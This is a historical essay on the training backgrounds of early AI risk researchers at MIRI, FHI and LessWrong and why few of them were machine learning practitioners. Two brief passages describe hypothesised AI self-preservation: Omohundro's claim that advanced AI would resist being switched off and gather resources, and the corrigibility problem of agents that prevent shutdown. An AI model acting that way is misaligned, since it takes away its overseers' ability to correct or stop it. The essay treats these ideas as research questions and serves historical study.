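# The disciplinary backgrounds of early AI risk researchers and their shortage of machine learning practitioners

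## Early AI risk research and the question about its skills

The early AI risk community consisted of the researchers and organisations that worked on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence from 2000 to 2016. They worried that AI systems more capable than people would pursue goals nobody had intended, and that nobody would be able to stop them. Most of these researchers came from mathematics, philosophy, software or physics. Few had trained a machine learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Much of their work consisted of proofs, definitions and conceptual arguments, and they ran very few experiments.

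Early AI risk researchers may have worked on logic because it was what they knew. But they may instead have already believed the problem was mathematical and recruited mathematicians to work on it. An outside observer would have seen much the same thing in either case.

### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they meant to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" themselves. Yudkowsky used that term for an advanced AI whose goals are provably or reliably good for humans. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page of dated events, the institute launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. It later helped fund OpenCog, an open-source AI project,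 and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In April 2013, a few months after the institute was renamed MIRI, its executive director announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI's core research team had only three people at the start of summer 2015, according to its *Final fundraiser day* (2015). A fourth joined in August, and three more hires were to follow. By September 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff and a budget of about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014 (MIRI 2016). It hoped to stop growing once it had between 13 and 17 researchers.

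The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, describes a group from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history he warns is not unbiased. In the early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of its research concerned the ethics of human enhancement. It hired its technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, while Bostrom was expanding a chapter on AI into his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, helped by large grants after 2016, and closed in April 2024.

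Yudkowsky started the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2009 and seeded it with his own posts from Overcoming Bias, a group blog with roots at FHI. In a review of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes, MIRI called LessWrong "a key venue" for its recruitment and said that many of its visiting fellows had first come across the institute there.

Little AI risk research took place outside these circles. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began funding MIRI in 2016, said one reason for its support was that few people or organisations worked on AI risk full-time. Such small numbers limit what anyone can infer from them. When MIRI's core team had three members, one new hire could change the team's mix of training and work experience more than a decade of trends in the wider field could.

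### What agent foundations consisted of

Agent foundations was MIRI's research on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, where an agent is any system that chooses actions to reach goals. Most of the work predates the name. MIRI published the agenda in December 2014. According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the words "agent foundations" were added to the title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a new one on machine learning.

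Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue for doing theory first in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They start from an experiment in which a search algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have discovered this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. They conclude that even extensive tests are not enough when a system is smarter than its testers and a mistake could be catastrophic, and that one also needs to understand why the system should behave well.

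Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical understanding of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play using a tree of all possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but the description made clear what practical chess programs should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein grant that application came before theory in many fields. They claim only that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people. Someone who rejects that claim has little reason to prefer their agenda to experiments.

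Four topics made up the largest part of the programme:

- How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? The standard theory of ideal prediction keeps the predictor outside the thing it predicts.
- What does it mean to ask what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do? An agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself needs an answer, because the copy will always make the same move.
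- How should an agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has no time to prove? Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.
- How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than it is?

The agenda also covered ways for an agent to learn what humans value, and agents that tolerate correction. For example, an agent might let people switch it off and have no incentive to press the off switch itself or stop people from pressing it.

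The question about successors illustrates the work. Suppose an agent takes an action only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A person would approve at once, on the grounds that their own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way.

The agent cannot take this step. Write S for "this action is safe" and □S for "T contains a proof that this action is safe". The agent knows that □S will hold for anything the successor does. To conclude S, it must be able to prove □S → S for actions it has not examined. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. If T is strong enough to express arithmetic and proves □S → S, then T already proves S. The agent can therefore rely on the successor's proofs only for actions it could have proved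 safe by itself. If it adopted □S → S for all statements, it could prove anything, including contradictions. It also cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because a successor whose every action is predictable would not be smarter than the agent.

MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. The LessWrong post *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains several attempted repairs from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. One is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the parent's stronger axioms can prove consistent. That works for a generation, but each successor then has to build something weaker than itself, and after finitely many steps no further successor can be trusted. A cleverer construction keeps the trust from dropping below a fixed level, but the resulting agent believes that standard set theory is inconsistent. The post describes this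 as a technical success but does not recommend it for real agents. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical systems would not reason in pure logic, but they thought the toy problem was worth studying because many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at probabilistic versions.

Nobody has to train a model to do any of this. A contributor needs mathematical logic, patience and a whiteboard.

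### What a machine learning practitioner does

In this history, a machine learning practitioner is someone who has trained models and run experiments on them, in a degree, a job or published work. A degree in mathematics or computer science is not enough by itself. Some cases are borderline, even in a group as small as MIRI's. For example, MIRI says one of its 2015 recruits wrote a doctorate on applications of algebraic geometry to machine learning models. That is mathematical work about models, and it does not show that the recruit had trained any.

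A machine learning practitioner's daily work consists mostly of repeated experiments. They collect and clean data, choose a model and a measure of error, write the training code and start a run that may take minutes or weeks. Then they look at the curves, try to work out why the model did worse than expected, change something and run it again. They hold back some of the data to test whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its examples. Much of the skill is in diagnosis, because a mistake in the training code often produces no error message and only makes the model learn slightly less well than it should. It takes experience to tell such a mistake from a bad idea.

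Proving theorems trains a different kind of judgement from running experiments. A correct proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including systems that nobody has built, but the usual danger is that the assumptions leave out something important about real systems. Experimenters test one model on one set of data, so their usual concern is whether the result will carry over to the next model. People who are good at spotting one of these problems have often had little practice with the other, so the shortage of machine learning practitioners might have mattered even in a group of very able mathematicians.

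Deep learning, machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used such a network to win the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Similar gains in speech recognition, translation and game playing followed within a few years.

MIRI, FHI and LessWrong all predate the deep learning progress of the 2010s, which Sandberg recalls surprised even insiders. Few people in 2008 expected trained neural networks to lead to advanced AI, so the shortage of machine learning practitioners then is unsurprising. Timing is a weaker explanation for the shortage in 2015. MIRI held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, the same autumn as the ImageNet result, and committed itself to mathematics the following spring. It did not announce a second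 agenda, on the alignment of advanced machine learning systems, until July 2016, in *New paper* (2016). That agenda was to take about half of the researchers' time, but it was a survey of research areas and design principles, which can be written without running machine learning experiments.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that researchers' skills determined their style of research, because people work on problems they know how to attack. If so, machine learning practitioners who joined the field would have run experiments even when they agreed with MIRI about the danger, and a theorist who learned to train models would have moved towards experiments without changing any prior belief. Skills might also have shaped researchers' beliefs. In the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced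 systems, and cited personal experience of how much even a primitive prototype helps. A community with more people who had that kind of experience might have described the problem differently from the start.

Alternatively, the framing may have come first. People who believed that safe AI first needs a mathematical theory of ideal agents and their goals would have produced theory and recruited theorists. In that case, the view should appear in writing before the team took shape, and MIRI should have justified its demand for mathematics by the nature of the problem. Machine learning practitioners who accepted the framing should have put their experience aside and proved theorems, while people who abandoned it should have changed their work first and acquired new skills afterwards. The criteria by which Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics fit this account. They wanted problems that researchers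 could tackle before anyone had a design for a smarter-than-human system, and that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way. These criteria would have steered even an experienced engineer away from mainstream machine learning. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote this in 2014, when MIRI had already turned to mathematics, so it could just as well be a good rationale for what the staff already knew how to do.

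Skills and framing may also have had a common origin in the founders and the online circles where they recruited, and little effect on each other. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field up to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Yudkowsky had been writing for transhumanist mailing lists before MIRI existed. An audience that enjoys long essays on probability and decision theory will include plenty of mathematically minded programmers, and many of them will also come to share the essayist's view of AI. If so, people who reached AI risk by another route should differ from the LessWrong recruits in both training and outlook. Among the recruits, differences in training should have little effect on their work, and taking a course in machine learning should not change it much.

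Hiring may also have reinforced the original mix of backgrounds. Workshops on logic attract logicians, staff find it easiest to judge applicants who resemble them, and the people they hire run the next workshops. If so, the original mix could have been close to an accident, and it should become more uniform over time, or at least outlast whatever first produced it, until a large outside change disturbs it. The evidence from the 2015 hires is mixed. According to MIRI, one of them had attended its earliest workshops and another had come through its summer fellows programme, but the fourth member of the core team, who joined that August, had studied machine learning at Stanford.

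A lack of money, computing power or reputation could by itself explain why a small charity stayed away from experiments, whatever its staff knew or believed.

All four explanations could be partly true, and all are compatible with MIRI having employed many mathematicians and done a lot of mathematics, so counting degrees will not distinguish between them. People whose training would lead them to one kind of work and whose beliefs would lead them to another are more useful cases. If a machine learning practitioner accepts MIRI's framing and keeps running experiments, that favours the explanation based on skills, while a switch to proving theorems favours the one based on framing. A mathematician who gives up the framing but keeps working on proofs would also be evidence for skills.

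## What the early researchers had trained in

At least ten people who worked on AI risk before 2017 had trained machine learning models. Only two of them worked at MIRI, and one of those two ran a separate software project. Most of MIRI's other researchers had studied mathematics.

### Who had trained models

The table lists 25 people who worked on catastrophic risk from AI before 2017. "Yes" in the last column means the person was a machine learning practitioner by the end of 2016. "Borderline" means their work was close to machine learning but may not have involved training models. "No" means they are not known to have done such work, though some may have experimented in private. The years are when each person began working or publishing on AI risk, and several are approximate. The training column includes degrees still in progress at the end of 2016.

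Horgan writes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that Yudkowsky never attended college. In the same interview, Yudkowsky calls himself a decision theorist. Timelines is the source for the dates for several MIRI staff members and for Soares's earlier job at Google. Most of the other entries are provisional because they are based on general biographical knowledge rather than a check of each person's CV.

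| Person | Main affiliation | From | Highest training | Other work | Practitioner by end of 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | 2000 | No college | Writing on AI and rationality | No |
| Ben Goertzel | MIRI | 2007 | Doctorate, mathematics | AI companies, analysis of genetic data | Yes |
| Marcello Herreshoff | MIRI | about 2007 | Bachelor's, mathematics | Student | No |
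| Carl Shulman | MIRI | about 2009 | Bachelor's, philosophy; some law school | Finance and law | No |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | 2014 | Degree in mathematics | Student | No |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | 2014 | Bachelor's, computer science | Software engineer at Google | No |
| Patrick LaVictoire | MIRI | 2015 | Doctorate, mathematics | Academic mathematics, a search company | Borderline |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI | 2015 | Master's, computer science | Machine learning research at Stanford | Yes |
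| Andrew Critch | MIRI | 2015 | Doctorate, mathematics | Finance | Borderline |
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | 2015 | Doctorate, mathematics | Combinatorics | No |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI (co-author) | 2016 | Degree in mathematics | Student | No |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | by 2003 | Doctorate, philosophy | Academic philosophy | No |
| Anders Sandberg | FHI | 2006 | Doctorate, computational neuroscience | Neural network models of memory | Borderline |
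| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | 2011 | Doctorate, mathematics | Computational biochemistry | No |
| Daniel Dewey | FHI | by 2012 | Bachelor's, computer science | Software engineer at Google | No |
| Owain Evans | FHI | about 2011 | Doctorate, philosophy | Models that infer human preferences | Yes |
| Steve Omohundro | Independent | by 2008 | Doctorate, physics | Machine learning research | Yes |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | by 2008 | Doctorate, AI | Reinforcement learning research | Yes |
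| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | by 2012 | Doctoral student, theoretical computer science | Algorithms | No |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | by 2013 | Doctoral student, machine learning | Machine learning research | Yes |
| David Krueger | University of Montreal | 2013 | Master's, computer science | Deep learning research | Yes |
| Victoria Krakovna | Future of Life Institute, DeepMind | 2014 | Doctorate, statistics | Interpretable machine learning models | Yes |
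| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | about 2014 | Doctorate, computer science | Professor of AI | Yes |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | by 2016 | Doctorate, reinforcement learning theory | Software verification | Borderline |
| Dario Amodei | Google, OpenAI | 2016 | Doctorate, physics | Speech recognition at Baidu | Yes |

The list includes ten machine learning practitioners, four borderline cases and eleven people with no known machine learning experience. MIRI accounts for two of the ten practitioners and seven of the eleven with no known experience. Eight people on the list trained mainly in mathematics, and seven of them worked with MIRI. Nine trained in computer science or AI, but only two of them were at MIRI.

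The overall share of 40% is not an estimate for the early field, because people outside MIRI and FHI are on the list partly as well-known exceptions, and including all the philosophers at FHI would make the share much lower. The MIRI entries are more useful because they include most of the people who did MIRI's technical research. The share of practitioners among these eleven people is 18% if neither of the borderline cases, LaVictoire and Critch, counts as one, and 36% if both do.

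### Practitioners who wrote theory

The ten practitioners had done different kinds of work. Evans helped build probabilistic models that infer what people want from their choices, including people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Krakovna trained neural networks alongside simpler statistical models to make the networks' behaviour easier to interpret. Amodei had worked on large speech recognition systems. These three, together with Steinhardt and Krueger, come closest to the kind of practitioner that later critics thought the field lacked.

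Omohundro's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that skills determine research style. He had years of experience in machine learning when he published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, but he argued from the theory of rational choice and ran no experiments. Timelines summarises his thesis as the claim that a sufficiently advanced AI will try to preserve itself and gather resources. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that a system usually can't achieve its goal once it has been switched off.

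No experiment in 2008 could have tested the claim directly, because no system was capable enough to have such drives in the relevant sense. Omohundro may have written theory because of how he saw the problem, or because the technology left him no alternative, so his case is weaker evidence for framing than it first appears. But he clearly wrote in a style that MIRI's researchers would have found familiar, despite his experience with models.

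Legg's doctorate, which he completed in 2008, is theoretical too. With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ that give the agent a bounded total reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. Like Shannon's account of ideal chess, the definition describes a standard that practical methods might approximate.

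Leike also studied under Hutter, and he counts as borderline because his doctorate consists mainly of theorems about idealised learning agents. A database of degrees would list both him and Steinhardt as machine learning researchers, although their daily work in 2015 was very different. Some of the mathematical style in early AI risk research came from academic AI, where a small group of theorists had been studying ideal agents for their own reasons.

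MIRI once had a machine learning practitioner in a senior position. Goertzel, who became its director of research in 2007, had previously applied machine learning to genetic data, among other work. According to Timelines, he worked only on OpenCog while at MIRI, an open-source AI project that 11 interns joined in the summer of 2008 with funding from a Google programme for student developers. MIRI then gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. His departure left MIRI without a senior researcher who built AI systems, more than two years before it publicly committed to mathematics.

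That order of events fits the framing explanation slightly better than the skills explanation, because an organisation limited by its staff's skills would have had some reason to keep the project that used different ones. But MIRI also had ordinary reasons to cut back. The executive director who had been in charge when OpenCog began had left, and MIRI had discovered a theft of more than $100,000 in 2009.

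### Krueger's route into machine learning

David Krueger believes he was the second person to enter the field of AI largely because he was worried about human extinction. He thought he was the first until he learned that Evans, who had supervised him during an internship, had done so a couple of years earlier.

In 2007, Krueger first heard the case for AI as a decisive event in history from a fellow student at Reed College who admired the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took the few related courses that Reed offered and was disappointed by machine learning, which seemed to him like statistics under another name. In the summer of 2009, during a neuroscience research placement, he heard a five-minute lecture on deep learning, which ended with the conventional view that neural networks did not work.

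Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably a century away. In late 2012, while considering graduate study in any of seven subjects, he happened to watch Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks. Hinton's team had just won the ImageNet contest, and the course included a network that generated text one character at a time. Krueger now thought human-level AI might be a couple of decades away, and he decided to join a deep learning group. He started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, where he still had to learn basic programming.

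Krueger was worried about AI before he learned to run experiments on models. He had never fully accepted the argument that superintelligent systems would necessarily want to take over the world, but he thought people might build systems that did through recklessness or negligence. Someone with this view has good reason to study the systems people are actually building, and less reason to wait for a theory of ideal agents.

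Krueger's choice of field seems to have depended at least as much on which technology he thought mattered as on how dangerous he thought AI would be. Many people at MIRI were just as worried, but he differed from them in concluding, in 2012, that deep learning would probably lead to advanced AI. An equally worried student with a different opinion about neural networks could have gone into logic.

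Krueger's experience in Montreal also helps to explain the shortage of practitioners. He expected the experts to have good reasons for not worrying, to look forward to humanity's replacement, or to have never thought much about it. He recalls that most of them had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger replied that it would eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

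The subject came up again after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought the reported concerns came from people reading too much science fiction. Krueger disagreed on the group's mailing list, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. Few practitioners from a laboratory like this would have applied to MIRI, whatever its job advertisements asked for.

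Krueger's exact place in the order is doubtful. He wrote his account more than a decade later, after he had become known for these concerns, and people tend to remember their past as more consistent than it was. Nobody can verify the motives of everyone who entered AI before 2013. Around the end of 2011, Shulman already knew of several people with a serious interest in MIRI's work who were taking doctorates in AI. He did not say why they had started, but some may have had the same motive as Evans and Krueger. It is easier to believe that the number of people with this motive was very small, since Krueger spent years in one of the leading deep learning groups looking for people who shared his concern.

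### How many people there were

Very few people worked full-time on the technical side of AI risk at the start of the 2010s. Around the end of 2011, a LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky's years of blogging had not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for MIRI. Shulman did not dispute this in his reply. He thought Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the work, with Herreshoff contributing less, and Yudkowsky had been busy for several years with his blogs and a book. Nobody on MIRI's staff had a doctorate at that point.

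Shulman also explained that the interested students had not joined because MIRI had no real core team or research programme. He was confident that with abundant funding it could assemble competent researchers, including people with doctorates from the best AI and computer science departments. So at least some potential practitioners were in contact with MIRI before it turned to mathematics. It is unclear whether they would have trained models there, because MIRI had not yet decided what its team should do.

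By then Armstrong and Dewey were joining FHI, which brought the two institutes to perhaps three or four technical researchers, depending on how one counts Yudkowsky's time. MIRI grew to seven researchers only in 2015 and 2016.

The number of organisations grew faster than MIRI did. Timelines lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Foundational Research Institute among the new arrivals of 2013, followed by the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts in 2014, OpenAI in 2015 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Adding up their staff would not give the number of technical researchers, because AI Impacts, for example, studied forecasting, and most of OpenAI's staff worked on making AI more capable. Doctoral students like Steinhardt and Krueger are also hard to count, since they spent much of their time on ordinary machine learning research.

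The field was so small that Krueger's choice of online course and Soares's decision to leave Google each changed its mix of skills by several percentage points.

### Who read LessWrong

MIRI drew many of its recruits from LessWrong, whose surveys give some idea of how common AI researchers were among its readers. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, lists 1,090 responses in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013, 1,503 in 2014 and 3,083 in 2016, with no survey in 2015. The 2016 survey also sought out people who had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and forums. From 2012 to 2014 the organisers counted AI separately from other academic computing and from practical computing, which includes most programmers.

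| Survey | Responses | AI | Other academic computing | Practical computing | Mathematics | Philosophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 43 (3.9%) | 366, including practical computing | counted with academic computing | 15 | 39 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 39 (3.3%) | 72 | 344 | 109 | 36 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 47 (2.9%) | 107 | 505 | 139 | 41 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 42 (2.8%) | 106 | 477 | 121 | 36 |

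The number of people in AI hardly changed in four years, while deep learning was becoming the dominant method in the field. Programmers were by far the largest group. In 2014, there were more than ten programmers for every person in AI and almost four for every mathematician.

These answers are a poor measure of how many readers had trained models. Many people who worked in AI in 2011 didn't use machine learning. A programmer who built spam filters would probably have chosen practical computing, and others with relevant experience may have chosen statistics, finance or neuroscience. In 2013, AI, other academic computing and statistics together made up 10.8% of responses. This is a reasonable high guess for the share of practitioners, since most of the academic computer scientists had probably never trained a model, though some of the programmers had.

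The number of mathematicians rose from 15 to 109 between 2011 and 2012, although total responses grew by only 10%. LessWrong can't have gained that many mathematicians in a year, so the organisers must have changed the options or readers must have understood them differently. The 2011 figures are therefore not really comparable with the rest. Students also complicate the figures, since they made up between 37% and 43% of respondents and many presumably gave their subject as their profession.

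The respondents had also chosen to take part, and it is hard to say which way this biased the results. The organiser of the 2012 survey found that many people close to the community had not known about the survey. About half the respondents in each of the three later surveys had never posted or commented. Only 40% of those who answered in 2013 said they had taken an earlier survey, so the population also changed quickly.

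Most LessWrong readers were not potential AI risk researchers. In the site's 2014 survey, only 16% of respondents thought unfriendly AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe that would kill more than 90% of humanity, and more chose an engineered pandemic. MIRI was more likely to notice people who wrote substantial posts than people who only read the site. In all, 102 respondents had posted in LessWrong's main section. If they worked in AI at the same rate as the other respondents, about three of them did.

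### What a team of six can prove

A small team can easily contain no practitioners by chance. Suppose that a share p of the recruiting pool has trained models, and that an organisation picks n people from the pool at random. Each pick misses the practitioners with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n picks miss them is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the pool are practitioners, the chance that a team of six has none is 0.95^6, or about 74%. The table gives the same probability for the surveyed shares and some higher values.

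| Share of practitioners in the pool | Probability that a team of six has none |
| --- | --- |
| 2.8% (AI in the 2014 survey) | 84% |
| 3.9% (AI in the 2011 survey) | 79% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10.8% (the high guess from 2013) | 50% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 39% | 5% |

The last row follows the usual statistical convention of calling a result surprising if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a team of six without practitioners is surprising only if at least about two in five people in the pool were practitioners. No plausible reading of the LessWrong surveys gives a share that high. If the share was 2.8%, an organisation would have to hire 106 people, none of them practitioners, before the absence became surprising. That is many times larger than any research team MIRI planned.

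In practice, recruits often come in clusters rather than at random, because people recommend their friends and a workshop on logic gathers people who like logic. Some clusters contain several practitioners, but most contain none. Even if the share of practitioners in the pool stays the same, chance and friendship alone would therefore probably produce teams without any practitioners more often than the formula predicts.

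Six people in the first table joined MIRI's research staff between 2014 and 2016: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant. One of them, Taylor, had done machine learning research. Practitioners made up 2.8% of LessWrong readers, so a random team of six readers would include at least one only 16% of the time. MIRI therefore did slightly better than chance, which is weak evidence that it was open to practitioners and is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping them out.

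The number of mathematicians is much harder to explain by chance. Four of the six recruits had trained in mathematics, but only 8% of respondents in 2014 gave it as their profession. At that rate, a random team of six would include four or more mathematicians about once in 1,900 draws. The comparison is unfair because it sets the recruits' degrees against the readers' professions, and many programmers have mathematics degrees. But even if a quarter of readers had trained in mathematics, the probability of drawing four or more would be only about 4%. Three of the six also had doctorates, compared with 7% of respondents.

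MIRI's research staff therefore did not reflect its audience. The online community consisted largely of programmers, but only one of the six recruits, Soares, came directly from a job as a software engineer. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that skills and framing both originated in that community. Mathematicians were overrepresented among the recruits relative to the readership, where they were a small minority. MIRI may have preferred them, or they may have been the people who most enjoyed its problems and came to its workshops. By 2014 these explanations would be difficult to separate, because MIRI had already announced that it would work on mathematics, which gave logicians more reason than programmers to apply.

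Chance also can't explain why MIRI recruited from this pool. MIRI could have recruited from machine learning laboratories, where every candidate would have been a practitioner. Krueger's experience suggests that few of them would have been interested before 2014, but a few would have been enough for a team of six.

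## Whom MIRI tried to hire

MIRI's leaders often explained in public whom they wanted to hire, and why. In 2001 they wanted brilliant programmers, by 2009 exceptional talent of almost any kind, in 2012 young mathematicians and computer scientists, and in 2018 software engineers. They wanted very high ability throughout, but the skills they asked for changed with their view of the work. This favours the explanation that the framing came first, although public statements can't show who applied or whom MIRI turned down.

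### From programmers to prodigies

MIRI first planned to build an AI itself, so it needed programmers. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, a mailing-list message of July 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that a loosely associated programmer, perhaps a part-time volunteer, could write a part of the program if it had clear boundaries. But he expected coding a mind to be more complicated than that, and to need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". In an early web page for people who wanted to program a "seed AI", one that would improve its own design, he also expected few places for anyone short of a genius.

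Yudkowsky doubted that most educated people could help. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalls how hard it was to explain to one man, who was eager to start on Friendly AI work, that he had no hope. The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding anyone. Yudkowsky comments that people struggle to distinguish levels of ability above their own. He objected to the man's ability and doesn't seem to have minded that the degree was in chemistry.

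In a LessWrong discussion in 2009, a reader suggested that MIRI look for people at Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Yudkowsky answered that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted people from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the programming olympiads, along with other young stars and some older, experienced ones. "The professional skills I need don't exist," he wrote, so he looked for proof that people were talented and learned fast. His list was only partly mathematical, and he said he wanted as much "diversity of genius" as he could fit into a very small group.

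Yudkowsky also explained why he gave little weight to experience of building AI. When the discussion turned to Goertzel, who was still MIRI's director of research, Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was working on general AI, which he considered an entirely different problem from Friendly AI. He thought writing code was easy and the hard part was knowing which code to write. He knew he could not yet write a Friendly AI, and saw no need to spend five years programming to find that out.

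If Yudkowsky was right, an engineer from Google had little advantage over a gifted student. This view was also convenient for a small charity. But one reader, who had competed in the informatics olympiad, pointed out that Google wanted much the same people and had far more money to attract them.

MIRI was less demanding about visitors. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) invited people to join MIRI's projects and described knowledge of theoretical computer science as helpful. Someone already involved told applicants that motivation and interest mattered most, and that they did not have to share MIRI's particular beliefs. So MIRI may not have screened its visitors for the framing, though few people unsympathetic to it would have wanted to go.

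Yudkowsky himself said in a 2011 interview that he would probably have to spend at least a year studying mathematics before he returned to the decision theory of self-modifying systems. When the interviewer asked why, he answered, "A sense of inadequacy." He expected the problems to require more mathematics than he knew, though not very deep mathematics.

This counts against the simplest version of the skills explanation, because Yudkowsky chose his problem first and then concluded that he was underprepared for it. His habits as a writer and self-taught decision theorist may still have drawn him to a problem he could work on with pencil and paper.

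### The case for young mathematicians

In June 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote a series of posts about what donations could buy. One of them, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012), argued that MIRI was recruiting in mathematics and computer science because much of the work on Friendly AI and better decision theories would require researchers to invent new mathematics. He wanted young people in particular because he thought they were more open to radical ideas like AI risk and less entrenched in careers and status games, and because he believed the ability to invent mathematics declines with age.

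Only the last of these reasons concerns mathematics. The other two are about whom MIRI could persuade, and they apply equally to machine learning students. Muehlhauser was also recruiting computer scientists, so his criteria did not exclude such students, but they did not favor them either.

Muehlhauser's plans for outreach leaned further towards mathematics. He thought one of MIRI's best recruiting tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky that had a surprising number of readers in mathematics and computer science departments. MIRI was looking into printing the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and handing them out in leading departments. It was also preparing SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability, at a cost of roughly $30,000. With more money, he wanted to sponsor events like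 the International Mathematical Olympiad and a high school programming contest run by TopCoder.

He did not mention any machine learning events. The website Kaggle had run public predictive modelling contests since 2010, so MIRI could have looked for young talent there in much the same way.

Muehlhauser also proposed writing up the open problems in Friendly AI and sending them to people who might find them interesting even if they did not think AI risk was important. Anyone who joined MIRI this way would have had the skills and an interest in the mathematics first, and perhaps come to share its concern about AI risk later.

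A reader asked Muehlhauser for advice for young programmers. He answered that MIRI needed lots of help "besides elite young math/compsci talent" and referred the reader to his colleague Louie Helm. One commenter took this for a brush-off, while another thought Muehlhauser only meant that there were many ways to help.

The claim about age met more resistance. One reader asked whether MIRI would turn away Edward Witten, a celebrated mathematical physicist who was then 60, and Muehlhauser said of course it would not. Another cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, according to which mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of that rate, while the average quality of their work stays the same. The same reader then remembered once citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive. A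 third noted that Simonton had relied on a lot of research from the 1960s or earlier, while the conflicting studies used mostly newer data.

Few 20-year-olds in 2012 had trained many models, so a recruiter who concentrated on students would have found few experienced machine learning practitioners, even without any preference for mathematics.

### Olympiad-level ability and five other requirements

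Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, described the people MIRI would need if it ever tried to build a Friendly AI. He called them "superhero mathematicians". They would have to meet at least six requirements:

- high intelligence and mathematical skill, probably at the level of an IMO medallist, because they would need to create a lot of new mathematics
- trustworthiness, because outsiders who cared less about safety could make the team's work more dangerous
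- altruism, because the fate of humanity might be in their hands
- determination, because the problem was very difficult
- deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that a hedge fund or Google could not hire them away with dangerous knowledge in their heads
- unusual rationality, partly to avoid philosophical confusion

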